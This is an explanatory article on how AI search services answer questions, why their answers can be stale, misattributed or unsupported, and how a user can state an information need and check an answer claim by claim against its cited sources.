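# Human judgement in AI-assisted search: stating what is needed and checking what comes back

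## How people, search and language models share the work of answering a question

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that deals with searching a large collection for documents relevant to what a person wants to know. For most of its history, a library catalogue or web search engine gave people a list of documents, and they read some of them and worked out an answer. Since 2023, the big search companies have added a large language model at the end of that process. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text that produces new text in reply to a prompt. People now type a question and get back a few paragraphs, usually with links.

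AI search usually relies on what engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, described in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), the system fetches web documents that match the query, adds them to the prompt, and has the model write its answer from them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot work this way when they search the web. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary search results, work in nearly the same way. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than two billion users for them.

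The distinction between pointing to a source and giving an answer is older than the web. Sundin (2025), in *Theorising notions of searching, (re)sources and evaluation*, cites a 1961 monograph in which Brian Vickery imagined someone asking how high Mount Everest is. One reply gives a volume and page of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and the other gives the height. Vickery counted only the page reference as retrieval. Sundin argues that a reader can judge the Britannica from what she knows of it, but a figure on its own is hard to judge for anyone who doesn't already know the subject. His article unintentionally illustrates this by giving the height as 9,002 feet, about 20,000 feet too low.

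People still state what they need to find out, which retrieval researchers call the information need, and judge what comes back. With a list of links, they alternated between the two, changing the query when the results looked poor and trying another page when they distrusted the first. Potthast (2025), in *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, compares the newer services to automated reference librarians. The seeker states the need and receives a summary without seeing the searching, the weighing of sources or the synthesis. Potthast argues that this deprives seekers of their own sense of how difficult the question was and how the answer was shown to be valid.

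### One question, step by step

In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 public-service broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and graded the answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the results of this study, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of such broadcasters, ran with the BBC. The companies have changed their models since, so the study's cases are better evidence of the kinds of error that occur than of how often they occur now.

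The BBC's journalists asked Copilot, "Should I be worried about the bird flu?" The answer included the statement "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford", which came from a 2006 BBC article. The journalists graded finished answers, so they could not tell which of several possible steps had let the old article through.

The process starts with the person's words, and the same words can come from different needs. A poultry farmer who types that question has to decide whether to keep her birds indoors, while a parent may want to know whether it is safe to feed the ducks. If the service misidentifies the need, its answer will be useless even if every later step works. Gemini made this mistake when the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts were stuck in space. The reply addressed whether anyone was stranded at that moment, dismissed the idea as a misconception, and left out the two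 astronauts who had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. On Google, the wording also affects whether a person gets a generated answer. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found an AI Overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, against 9.5% of the rest.

Next the service turns the user's words into its own searches. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual methods, in which the model paraphrases the question, expands acronyms, adds synonyms, or guesses an answer and uses the guess as a search query. These methods find more documents but also bring in noise. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's live web search, found that one "thinking" model averaged 11.82 queries per answer over 3.20 rounds of searching, while the faster "instant" models averaged between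 1.06 and 2.36. The user's exact wording appeared among the searches in 5.5% of runs for one instant model and in none of the recorded runs for two others. Those two also searched only in English in about two thirds of their runs on Chinese questions. The study does not establish that the extra queries led to better candidates or better citations.

The number of queries sent at once varies between companies. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.3 was the only model that sent several at once, while Grok, DeepSeek and Claude sent one per round. On all the platforms, the queries were far shorter than the users' prompts. Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, describes a "query fan-out" in which the system runs multiple related searches across subtopics. For the bird flu question, a rewritten query might drop "should I be worried"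 and keep something like "bird flu vaccine trial". A 2006 article about a vaccine trial would closely match that query, even though the user asked a different question.

In the next step, retrieval, the system matches the queries against an index and fetches candidate documents. The typical failure is a missed document, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. A month after the May 2025 vote, RTP asked Copilot who had won Portugal's legislative elections, and Copilot answered about the 2024 elections. The index may not have returned the newer coverage, or the service may have dropped it after retrieval.

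Dropping is routine, because a model can take in only so much text at once and the service has to rerank the candidates and keep a few. Finding more documents therefore doesn't guarantee that they reach the answer, as *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points out: selection, reranking and limits on context can each remove them. Poor sources can also survive the cut. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer leaned on a satirical radio segment and presented it as fact. A reader cannot easily reconstruct such choices. Potthast observes that a citation makes a statement verifiable but often leaves unclear which sources lost out to the cited one. Scrolling down to the ordinary results helps only in part, since Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews appeared nowhere on the first page of results for the same query. (The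 cited domains were, on the whole, more credible than the first-page ones.)

The model then writes the answer, and it can misrepresent its sources. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked about Donald Trump's tariffs, Gemini answered that those on Canada and Mexico fell on certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". The cited White House page made clear that the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking. The model can also leave out what a reader needs. The Radio France evaluator described the Musk answer as having "zero context, nothing". Better sources do not prevent these problems. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews, and that the quality of a source and fidelity to it were largely independent.

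Last, the service attaches links. Google says its models identify more supporting pages while they generate the response, which suggests that some links are not the sources of the text they accompany. A link can also be in the wrong place. The one that Gemini gave for the satirical segment led to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, which contained none of the information in the answer.

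An engineer who knows which passages contain the answer can work out which step failed. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) attributes the error to the reranker if the retriever found such a passage and the reranker filtered it out. It attributes the error to generation if more than half of those passages reached the model and the answer is still wrong. The person who asked the question can't run this check, because she doesn't know which passages contain the answer.

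### Relevant, supported and wrong

The sentence about Oxford passes some tests and fails others, and everyday words like "good" or "accurate" blur the tests together.

Copilot's sentence is relevant, meaning that it bears on the information need, because somebody worried about bird flu would want to know about vaccines. It also seems to be supported, meaning that the cited source backs the claim. The EBU lists the case among those where the source was out of date, separately from those where an assistant misrepresented an up-to-date source. But the sentence is not correct. A claim is correct if it is true, whatever its source contains, and an article about a trial in 2006 is not evidence of one in 2025. The error is in the present-tense "is". If Copilot had used the past tense and given the year, the sentence would have been true and faithful to its source, but of little use.

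A statement can also be correct when the cited source doesn't support it. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was, the answer included two true statements, that Francis became pope in March 2013 and that he was the first from Latin America, but the link went to the Wikipedia article about Yle. The same answer named Francis as the current pope more than a month after his death, so any single verdict on the whole answer would have hidden something. It makes more sense to judge an answer claim by claim, where a claim is one statement that a person can check on its own.

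Reliability is how often a service gives answers that are correct, supported and complete enough for a stated use. It describes the service as a whole, so one stale article or one good answer doesn't determine whether Copilot is reliable. The stated use matters because an error rate that is tolerable for a pub quiz may be intolerable for a vet. To estimate reliability, somebody has to draw a sample of answers and have paid assessors or another language model label them.

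A person relies on an answer when she acts on it, for example by putting off asking her doctor about bird flu because Copilot's answer suggests a vaccine is on the way. Telling a pollster that she trusts AI does not yet amount to reliance. In a BBC survey released alongside the EBU study, slightly more than one in three UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, but this finding doesn't show what they do with the answers. Sadeddine and colleagues discuss the worry about overreliance, which is when people use an answer to make a decision even though it is false. Underreliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct answer, which at the least wastes time on looking it up again.

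### The triangle of 2023

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Chinese retrieval researchers held a two-day workshop on how language models would affect their field. More than thirty of them signed the resulting strategic report, *Information Retrieval Meets Large Language Models* (Ai, Bai and colleagues, 2023). They draw the new arrangement as a triangle, with retrieval models, language models and humans at the corners, and ask whether it needs all three.

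Retrieval models supply current, relevant external knowledge. Ai and colleagues argue that without them, a language model generates falsehoods and has no good way of combining new knowledge with what it learned in training. Language models supply internal knowledge and reasoning. Without them, only traditional search remains, which has no knowledge of its own, depends on the internet, and returns material without helping anyone understand it. Humans supply the needs. They are the "demanders and evaluators" of the service, and they also teach it human values.

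An index stores documents, some of which are false and a great many of which are old. The report by Ai and colleagues therefore overstates the case for retrieval when it says that a retrieval system avoids the problem of factual consistency because it stores and offers factual information. The Oxford article was real journalism, and a search system returned it with an error in it. In a different section, Ai and colleagues make a much sounder recommendation, that designers consider freshness, diversity and informativeness, as well as relevance, when a system selects documents for the model to write from.

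Ai and colleagues call people "evaluators" and name two losses if they were left out. Everyone would get identical information services, so the content might not match what a particular user intended. The services would also fail to take account of users' personalities and values, and so fit poorly with the values of society. Both points are reasonable, but they concern whether an answer suits people, and a false answer can suit them very well. Given the word "evaluators", it is surprising that neither loss is about errors slipping through.

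Ai and colleagues assume that people will judge whether information is reliable. Their abstract gives humans a central role in evaluating reliability, and in a passage on ranking they say that users still need to know which document is most relevant so that they can verify what the model generated. They offer no evidence that users do verify it, or that users catch the errors when they try. Among the open challenges, they note that a significant portion of models' explanations and citations are illogical, inappropriate or fake, and they suggest that models decline to answer when uncertain. They also consider manual review as a way of policing generated content on the web, but write that it takes too much time and does not scale.

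Later writers give reasons to lean either way. Potthast expects people to engage more carefully as the stakes rise, which would put human attention roughly where it is needed. But he also thinks the new interface takes away people's sense of how hard a question is, and people who can't tell that a question is hard have less reason to slow down. Sundin borrows from the library scholar Patrick Wilson three grounds for believing a text: its author, its publication history, and how plausible it seems to the reader. Readers can judge generated text without sources only by its plausibility. Citations let them check the other two, but only if they follow them. In the bird flu case, the date on the article would have been enough. A reader who stayed with the answer had only plausibility to go on, and a vaccine trial in Oxford sounds very plausible to anyone who lived through the Covid pandemic. It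 would take experiments to find out how many readers open the link and what they notice when they do, and Ai and colleagues did not run any.

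## Stating an information need so that an answer can be judged

The usefulness of Copilot's answer as a whole depends on what a reader needed to find out, so she could not have judged it from the date on the Oxford article. Her question, "Should I be worried about the bird flu?", gives very little indication of what she needed. Reference librarians dealt with questions like hers long before chatbots existed, and two older studies explain why people so often ask for something other than what they need.

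### From the need to the question

In the 1960s Robert Taylor taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians who handled specialised inquiries, including those of engineers and chemists. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) describes four levels of question. The visceral need may be only a vague dissatisfaction that the person couldn't put into words. The conscious need is a rambling mental description of what she is undecided about. The formalised need is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms. The compromised need is the question she presents, recast to fit what she thinks the library's files can deliver.

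Someone who reduces a worry to three keywords has produced what Taylor called a compromised need. He thought the librarian's skill lay in working back from it to the formalised need, or even the conscious one, before planning a search. His interviewees gave examples of why this matters. A request for an address in a directory became a search on moulds, a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* became a company proposal on commercial aviation, and someone who wanted to verify a place name turned out to need information on rat repellents.

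Taylor suggests that people ask such specific questions as if they were ashamed to show their ignorance. They often can't define what they want, but they can say why they want it, and most of the librarians considered that reason critical to the search. This evidence is testimony from experienced librarians, and Taylor says no quantitative data on the process existed. He had set out the four levels in earlier work, so the interviews don't establish them. He offers them as convenient points on a continuum.

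Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, argue that people struggle to state what they need for a more basic reason than embarrassment. They say a person starts searching because she has noticed a gap or an inconsistency in what she knows, which they call an anomalous state of knowledge. She would need some of the knowledge she lacks to specify exactly what would repair it. Yet most retrieval systems then worked on a "best-match" principle, returning the document that most resembled the query. Belkin and colleagues saw little reason to expect documents and queries to look alike, because an author writes a document from what she knows, while a query comes from what the searcher doesn't know.

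A group of researchers proposed that search systems should ask people to describe their problem instead of the information that would solve it. In their design study, they interviewed 35 people, turned each problem statement into a network of associated words, and sorted the networks by structure. They judged best-match retrieval intuitively appropriate for two of the 35. This figure is weak evidence about how often ordinary search fails, because it rests on the researchers' own reading of the networks and they did not compare search results. Their practical advice is more convincing, because a farmer who cannot name the regulation she needs can still explain that she has hens outside and has heard about an outbreak nearby.

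### When a model fills the gaps

When search returned a list of links, people could still find what they needed with a poor question. A farmer who searched for "bird flu" might see a notice for poultry keepers next to advice for patients and recognise at once which was meant for her. She might also learn a term from the notice and search again. Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) recall in *Information Farming* that the information scientist Marcia Bates described this as berry picking, in which people collect scattered pieces of information and each piece can change what they look for next.

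A generated answer is usually based on one reading of the question, chosen before the user sees anything. If the model answers the farmer as if she were a worried parent, she gets a fluent answer about human infection, with no notice for poultry keepers beside it to show her that her question could be read differently. Azzopardi and Roegiest argue that people's effort now goes into shaping the generated text, which they compare to farming: users plant a prompt, then prune the output and weed out its errors. In their example of weeding, a user tells the model that its formula for Bradford's law, which describes how articles on a subject are spread across journals, is wrong and supplies the right one. The user can do this because they already know the law, and somebody in an anomalous state of knowledge would have left the error in place.

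To test how well a model can guess the need behind a short query, researchers require written statements of the full need. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has many. As Soboroff explains in *Overview of TREC 2021*, TREC calls the statement of the need a "topic" and keeps it separate from the query, which is what the retrieval system receives. In 1996 TREC settled on a format of title, description and narrative, which became standard, though few of its current tasks use it.

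*Test Collections*, a UMBC lecture, reproduces a complete example of a stated information need. The title is "Falkland petroleum exploration". The description is a request for any available information on petroleum exploration in the South Atlantic near the Falkland Islands. Under the narrative, any document discussing such exploration is relevant, but documents about exploration in continental South America are not. The title is roughly what a person would type into a search engine, and nobody could work out from it alone that the mainland is excluded.

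In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) had language models write descriptions and narratives, which separate runs of the models then used to judge whether documents were relevant. They measured agreement with human assessors using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a 2004 TREC collection, one open model reached a kappa of 0.56 when it used topics that people had written, but 0.31 when it used full topics that a model had expanded from the query by guesswork.

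Adding one relevant and one irrelevant document to the query raised the figure to 0.42, and five of each brought it to 0.44. Adding up to four rephrasings of the query did not help. Topics that a model inferred from irrelevant documents alone were almost useless, with a kappa of 0.09 at best. The experiment measured judgements of documents, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot's answer fails to meet the user's need. But it suggests that a user who gets such an answer will gain more by showing the model something close to what she wants, and something she doesn't want, than by rephrasing the question.

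### Writing the need down

For someone to be able to check an answer against a stated need, the statement must specify the decision it serves, its scope and dates, which sources are acceptable, what would count as an answer, and what would be grounds for rejecting one. A TREC topic covers only some of these.

The decision comes first because the rest follows from it, including how sure one has to be. Beretta and Guerrini (2025), in *Everyday-Life Information-Seeking With AI*, imagine a person who asks ChatGPT about a squeaky door and later about a faulty sewing machine that she needs for a costume she cares about. She oils the hinges without much thought, but she is more cautious about the sewing advice and may ring her grandparents, who were tailors. The example is invented and comes from a position paper, but it is plausible.

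By contrast, TREC's organisers restricted narratives to what makes a document relevant or not, and removed motivation, explanation and definitions, according to *Topic Creation*, a set of TREC notes on its seventh and eighth conferences. This suits an assessor, who has to apply criteria to documents, but someone writing down her own need first has to work out the criteria from her motive.

Scope means the place, people or things that the answer has to be about. Dates need two entries, one for the period in question and one for the age of the source, because the two can differ. The Oxford article, for example, was a good source for 2006. Specific names and dates can also influence the search. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) describes a system for answering long questions. The system's instructions for planning a search tell the model to pick out important dates, places and abbreviations as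 exact-match terms. A model following these instructions can't pick out a county unless the user mentions it.

TREC topics can omit which sources are acceptable because everyone searches the same fixed set of documents. Web searches have no such limit, so an answer may rest on an unsuitable source. Radio France, for example, found that Gemini had drawn on a satirical segment. It helps to state which kinds of source can settle the question and which are useful only for finding those sources.

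Whether something counts as an answer depends partly on its form and length. Taylor's librarians asked about this because people arrive with an idea of what they will get. Someone searching outside her own field may want a review article, while a specialist would want everything on the subject. *The Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, which describes a test of AI systems that answer from retrieved documents, is a useful model.

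The track's overview (2026) reports that systems in that test received 105 long narratives and had to answer each in at most 400 words, linking every sentence to the documents that supposedly supported it. A user can ask for the same kind of answer. If "there isn't one" is an acceptable answer, she should say that too.

The grounds for rejecting an answer need the most care, because the most tempting wrong answers meet nearly every condition. Soboroff describes a TREC task that matched patients to clinical trials, in which assessors had a separate label for trials that would have suited the patient but for an exclusion rule. He notes that real users are extremely dissatisfied when a system shows them such trials.

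It is best to write down the grounds for judging an answer before reading it. One of Taylor's librarians had hoped that chemists and engineers who received conflicting measurements would weigh the experiments behind them. He guessed that 1% did. The others took the first number on the pile, averaged them all, or chose whichever best fitted the number they already had.

Here is how the poultry farmer might rewrite "Should I be worried about the bird flu?" as a question whose answer she can check. The flock and county are invented.

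| Part of the need | The farmer's version | In a TREC topic |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the law obliges me to bring my hens indoors tonight | Usually absent |
| Scope and dates | 40 hens in Norfolk, England; rules in force today | Description and narrative |
| Acceptable sources | The government's own notices; news reports only as a way to find them | Absent, because the collection is fixed |
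| What counts as an answer | Yes or no for a flock of 40, the date the order took effect, and a link to it; or "no order found" | Partly in the description |
| Grounds for rejection | The order has lapsed, covers another area or exempts small flocks; the answer gives only general advice | Narrative |

She can paste the middle column into the prompt almost unchanged. When the answer arrives, she opens the notice and looks for the county, date and flock size. She can now immediately reject a sentence about a vaccine trial in Oxford, even if the trial is real and current, because it doesn't affect what she does tonight. "No order found" is harder to check because she would see the same words if the search had failed, so she would have to look at the government's list of notices herself.

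Writing the need down may also show the farmer that she has chosen the wrong one. If there is an outbreak on the next farm, she may want the hens indoors whatever the law requires, and then she needs advice on the risk to the flock. Taylor told students who were recording their own searches to expect their question and their criteria for an answer to change as they searched. When that happens, the farmer should update what she wrote, or she may end up adjusting her need to fit whatever the model gave her.

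Keller and colleagues provide some evidence that written criteria make judges stricter. They had four language models judge documents for queries from Bing's search logs, first with the query alone and then with a description and narrative added by a model. The share of documents that the models judged relevant fell from 71% to 60% on one collection and from 63% to 51% on the other. Human assessors had judged 44% and 32% relevant. The four models also agreed with one another slightly more often. But nobody knows what the original Bing users wanted, so the added criteria could have made the models more consistent about the wrong need.

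### Questions that lead the answer astray

An underspecified prompt leaves out something that would change the answer. Medical questions are a good test of how much this matters, because the person asking often can't tell which details are important. Bean and colleagues gave members of the public ten clinical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and the right next step with a language model's help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the study and reports that these people did worse on both tasks than the same kind of model did alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources.

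Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such a gap can arise from the interaction as well as from the model's own errors. A model tested alone is given the scenario, but a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and may leave out the one that matters. She may also fail to pick the right suggestion out of the reply. Writing down her need helps with the first problem only if she knows which facts to include, and in medicine she often doesn't. A high score for a model tested alone is therefore weak evidence of how well a patient will do with it.

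Leading wording can skew results towards one answer. Suppose the farmer wants to leave her hens outside and types "evidence that small flocks are safe from bird flu". Best-match retrieval looks for documents that resemble the query, so it will favour pages that say small flocks are safe. A language model judging those pages may not correct for this. Keller and colleagues cite earlier research in which inserting a query's words into a document made models more likely to call it relevant. The question "Does bird flu spread to small flocks kept outdoors?" leaves room for either answer. The farmer can also ask for the best evidence on each side, although a service may then give a fringe view the same weight as a settled one.

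A false premise is harder to spot, because the question can sound neutral. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked chatbots which global investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025. No firm had done so, and the chatbots occasionally answered correctly but were more often wrong. The web contained many near misses, such as investments in 2025 by companies that were not investment firms, and commitments by investment firms in other years. A model can combine these into a convincing answer if it doesn't check every condition against the same source.

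The word "which" causes the problem here because the question can then only be answered with a name. "Did any global investment firm commit such a fund in 2025?" can be answered with no. The user can then require a single source that confirms the firm, the amount, the country and the year, and reject an answer that needs two. Telling a model to distrust every premise would be a mistake, though, because it can lead the model to reject true ones, as Gemini did when RTP asked about the astronauts stuck in space.

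### Asking back

Taylor's librarians did not expect people to arrive with a well-formed need, so they asked questions until the need was clear. When a man wanted information on "contact terminals", a librarian with experience in radio engineering asked whether he meant the spring terminals in plugs and jacks, or soldered ones. After a few exchanges, they established that he meant the wrapped type. The questions worked because the librarian knew what kinds of terminal there were. Asking only "Could you be more specific?" would have left the man to work out how to clarify his request.

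Belkin and colleagues' argument also suggests that a user may be unable to answer a clarifying question that asks her to specify the missing information. It is usually easier for her to answer "What are you going to do with this?" or to choose between concrete alternatives, such as rules for poultry keepers or symptoms in people. Taylor also describes librarians who broke off to make a brief search and came back to ask, "Is this what you mean?" A user can get similar help from a chatbot by asking it to list the ways it could read her question, or to show a few sources, before it answers.

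Each question takes the user time and effort. One of Taylor's librarians remarked that somebody who needs an answer in 30 minutes has already limited what the librarian can ask. Not every request needs a conversation, either. Librarians skipped the "why" when they assumed that the inquirer knew what he wanted, knew more than they did about the subject, and knew how to search for it. Taylor doubted that any of these assumptions was entirely true. A sensible rule for a chatbot would be to ask only when the possible replies would lead to different answers. Under that rule, it would ask the farmer which county she is in, but probably not why she keeps hens.

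A model that guesses what the user meant instead of asking still produces a complete answer, and the user has no sign that it guessed. A librarian who misunderstood could at least see that the inquirer looked puzzled. One of Taylor's interviewees complained that even a written request "doesn't help one bit", because writing gives no feedback. That is too harsh, since a written request gives the user something to check the answer against, but it is a fair warning to anyone who assumes that a long prompt must be clear.

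Sometimes a person can't answer a clarifying question because they are searching for someone else. Taylor's librarians met researchers whom a vice president had sent to the library without telling them why he wanted the information. The librarian had to find a tactful way to bring the vice president into the conversation. An assistant who types her manager's question into a chatbot is in the same position as those researchers, and she has to take any useful clarifying question back to the manager.

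## Checking an answer against its sources

The poultry farmer can check her answer by opening one government notice and looking for a county, a date and a flock size. Most generated answers take more work to check. The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected contained 12.9 claims on average and linked to about eight pages. Someone who skims a few of those pages will probably feel that the answer is well sourced, but won't know which of its claims the pages support.

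The following procedure is slower, but it gives her a verdict on each claim that matters:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Mark the claims that your decision rests on.
3. Open the page that the answer cites for each marked claim.
4. Find the passage that deals with the claim.
5. Label the claim supported, contradicted or not addressed.
6. Find out who wrote the page, when, and what they had to gain.
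7. Search separately for anything the answer leaves out.

Saving a copy of the answer before checking it is useful because the same search may later return a different one. Xu and colleagues compared overviews that Google produced for the same query on different days and found identical wording in 0.06% of pairs and identical sets of links in 0.24%.

### One answer, claim by claim

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put thousands of health questions to Google. In one of them, a parent wanted to know whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the pages it cited. The answer below is invented, but it contains the same instruction:

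> You don't usually need a doctor for a minor bump to the head. Hold a wrapped ice pack to the area and give paracetamol for a headache. Keep your child awake for the next few hours. He can play rugby again after a week.

Suppose the first two sentences link to the NHS page on head injuries and the third links to a first-aid page with nothing about sleep. The last links to Hull University Teaching Hospitals' leaflet for parents, *Head Injury and Concussion in Children*.

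The four sentences contain five claims, because the ice pack and the paracetamol need separate checks. When the parent takes a claim out of its sentence, she has to keep its conditions. "You don't usually need a doctor for a bump to the head" is a stronger claim than the answer's, because it omits the word "minor".

Tonight she has to decide whether to ring somebody and whether to let her son go to sleep. Only the claims about the doctor and about staying awake affect those decisions, so she should check them first. She can check the claims about rugby at the weekend.

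| Claim | Needed tonight? | On the cited page | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor bump doesn't usually need a doctor | Yes | NHS: people who don't need hospital can usually care for a child at home | Supported, loosely |
| Hold a wrapped ice pack to the area | No | NHS: the same advice | Supported |
| Give paracetamol for a headache | No | NHS: the same advice | Supported |
| Keep the child awake | Yes | Nothing about sleep | Not addressed |
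| He can play rugby after a week | No | Hull University Teaching Hospitals: no contact sports for at least three weeks | Contradicted |

A reader should be able to point to the sentence that backs a claim before she labels it supported. Finding the same number somewhere on the page isn't enough, because it may refer to something else, such as the adult dose of a medicine instead of the child's. Xu and colleagues gave their checking model a specific warning about swapped values like this.

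"Not addressed" takes the longest to establish, because she has to read the whole page to be sure that it contains nothing on the subject, while one sentence is enough to contradict a claim. The label also leaves open whether the claim is true, so she needs another source. The instruction to keep him awake is wrong, according to the NHS page she already has open for the ice pack, which says that a child doesn't need to stay awake if he is tired. Alder Hey's *Advice following Emergency Department attendance*, a leaflet from a children's hospital, also says that normal sleep is fine, but that parents should make sure a child who sleeps longer than usual is easy to wake.

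A supported claim can still be wrong if its source is out of date. Dayton Children's explains in *Is It OK for Kids to Sleep After a Possible Concussion?* that doctors used to recommend waking children regularly after a concussion and now recommend letting them rest. If an answer told the parent to wake her son every two hours and linked to a page from that earlier period, she would be right to label the claim supported, and she would find the mistake only by checking the page's date.

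Readers usually have to leave a page to find out who is behind it. Education Week (2023) describes how professional fact checkers open new tabs and look up what others have written about an unfamiliar site, a method called lateral reading. Its example is ILSI, an industry-funded institute whose website doesn't mention that Mars cut ties with it to avoid involvement in "advocacy-led studies", or that Coca-Cola left in 2021. Even distinguished academics are fooled when they judge sites outside their field. Mah, in *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, adapts lateral reading into a school lesson on AI answers. A generated answer has no author to look up, so students have to compare its claims with outside sources.

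The worst fault in the invented answer is an omission, which none of the five labels can reveal. The parent asked whether to call a doctor and was told that a minor bump doesn't usually need one, but not how to recognise a bump that isn't minor. A separate search for warning signs would lead her to the list from Hull University Teaching Hospitals, which includes confusion, seizures, trouble walking, and being unusually sleepy or hard to wake. She would also learn that an adult should supervise the child for the next 24 hours.

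The same search may turn up good sources that disagree. Dayton Children's, an American hospital, advises taking any child who might have a concussion to a doctor or an emergency room, which is stricter than the British advice. The NHS recommends that people who aren't sure call its 111 helpline, and this is a better reply to her question than anything in the answer she started with.

### How many claims fail

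Xu and colleagues did this splitting and labelling on a large scale. Their searches produced 7,583 AI Overviews, and they could check 7,491 of them. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, first to split each overview into single factual claims. A short overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, where American football teams choose new players, became 13 claims, including one that the first round would start at 8 p.m. on Thursday, April 23. The researchers then gave the model those claims and the text of every page the overview cited, and had it choose one of five labels for each claim.

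| Label | Share of 98,020 claims | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: a page directly supports the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Vague: the support is broader or less specific | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. |
| Ambiguous: the pages conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page gave 2023) |
| Incorrect: a page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages described a flyby) |
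| Omitted: no page addresses the claim | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS |

The study found that 11.0% of claims were unsupported. For 4.1% of claims, the cited pages contradicted the claim or conflicted with one another about it. For another 7.0%, the researchers found nothing matching the claim in the text they could retrieve. The researchers' university, WashU (2026), describes the whole 4% in its summary as claims that contradicted the source. But in about a third of those cases, the pages conflicted with one another, so a reader who opened only one might have found support.

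The study is generous in counting vague claims as supported. For the end time of the 2026 Oscars, one cited page gave 10:30 p.m. for the 2025 ceremony and another gave a typical running time. Someone who needed to know when the ceremony would end would be right to want better evidence. Copilot's answer about a vaccine trial in Oxford has the same weakness, because it used a source about one year to support a claim about another.

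Two annotators then checked the model's work on 100 overviews. They found that only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but that the model had missed 273 facts, or about one in six. In the NFL example, the overview listed ESPN among the channels showing the draft, but the 13 claims include ESPN Deportes and the ESPN app and not ESPN itself. A person who splits an answer into claims by hand can make the same mistake, especially with lists.

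The annotators also relabelled 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In both disagreements, the model's label was too favourable. The annotators agreed with all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted", so the failures the model reported look real. The test is weaker evidence about failures the model may have missed, because the annotators checked only 20 of the 82,933 claims it labelled "clear".

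The 11.0% figure may also be too high, because the researchers didn't read social media or video pages, which may have contained some of the missing support. If such pages supported every contradicted or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Pages about weather forecasts and school closures were also a problem, because they had often changed by the time the researchers read them.

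A long answer can be likely to contain an unsupported claim even when the rate per claim is low. If each claim in a 20-claim answer has an 11% chance of being unsupported, and the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are supported is 0.89²⁰, or about 10%, so the chance that at least one is unsupported is about 90%. At a rate of 5.3% per claim, that chance is still 66%.

Real claims aren't independent. With 12.9 claims per overview, the same calculation gives about 22% of overviews fully supported, but Xu and colleagues found 41.9%. This is partly because overviews vary in length, and short ones have fewer claims that could fail. But failures also bunch together, as they did in the overviews about weather. A 20-claim answer should contain 2.2 unsupported claims on average whether or not the claims are independent, but when failures bunch, more answers have none and some have many.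 When one claim fails, it makes sense to be more suspicious of the others.

A cited site's reputation does little to help readers find unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues found that source quality and support are largely independent, measuring quality with credibility scores for web domains that run from 0 to 1 (Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41). Overviews on science cited the most credible domains of any topic, but 91.8% of their claims were supported, compared with 94.8% for health. Support depends on how the model used the page, which a score for the publisher doesn't measure. A reader who trusts a claim because it links to Reuters still hasn't checked whether the passage supports it.

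### Support and accuracy in medical answers

The health figure in that study comes from only 74 overviews of trending searches. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues examined far more, using 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with physicians' marking schemes. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions. HallOumi, a model built to compare generated text with source documents, classified only 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages.

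HallOumi was too strict. Human coders judged 67 of 100 statements supported, and HallOumi had marked 51 of those (76.1%) as supported. It had also marked as supported three of the 33 statements (9.1%) that the coders judged unsupported. If the true share of supported statements is *p*, HallOumi should therefore report 0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to the 0.471 it reported gives a corrected estimate of about 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction is based on only 100 statements.

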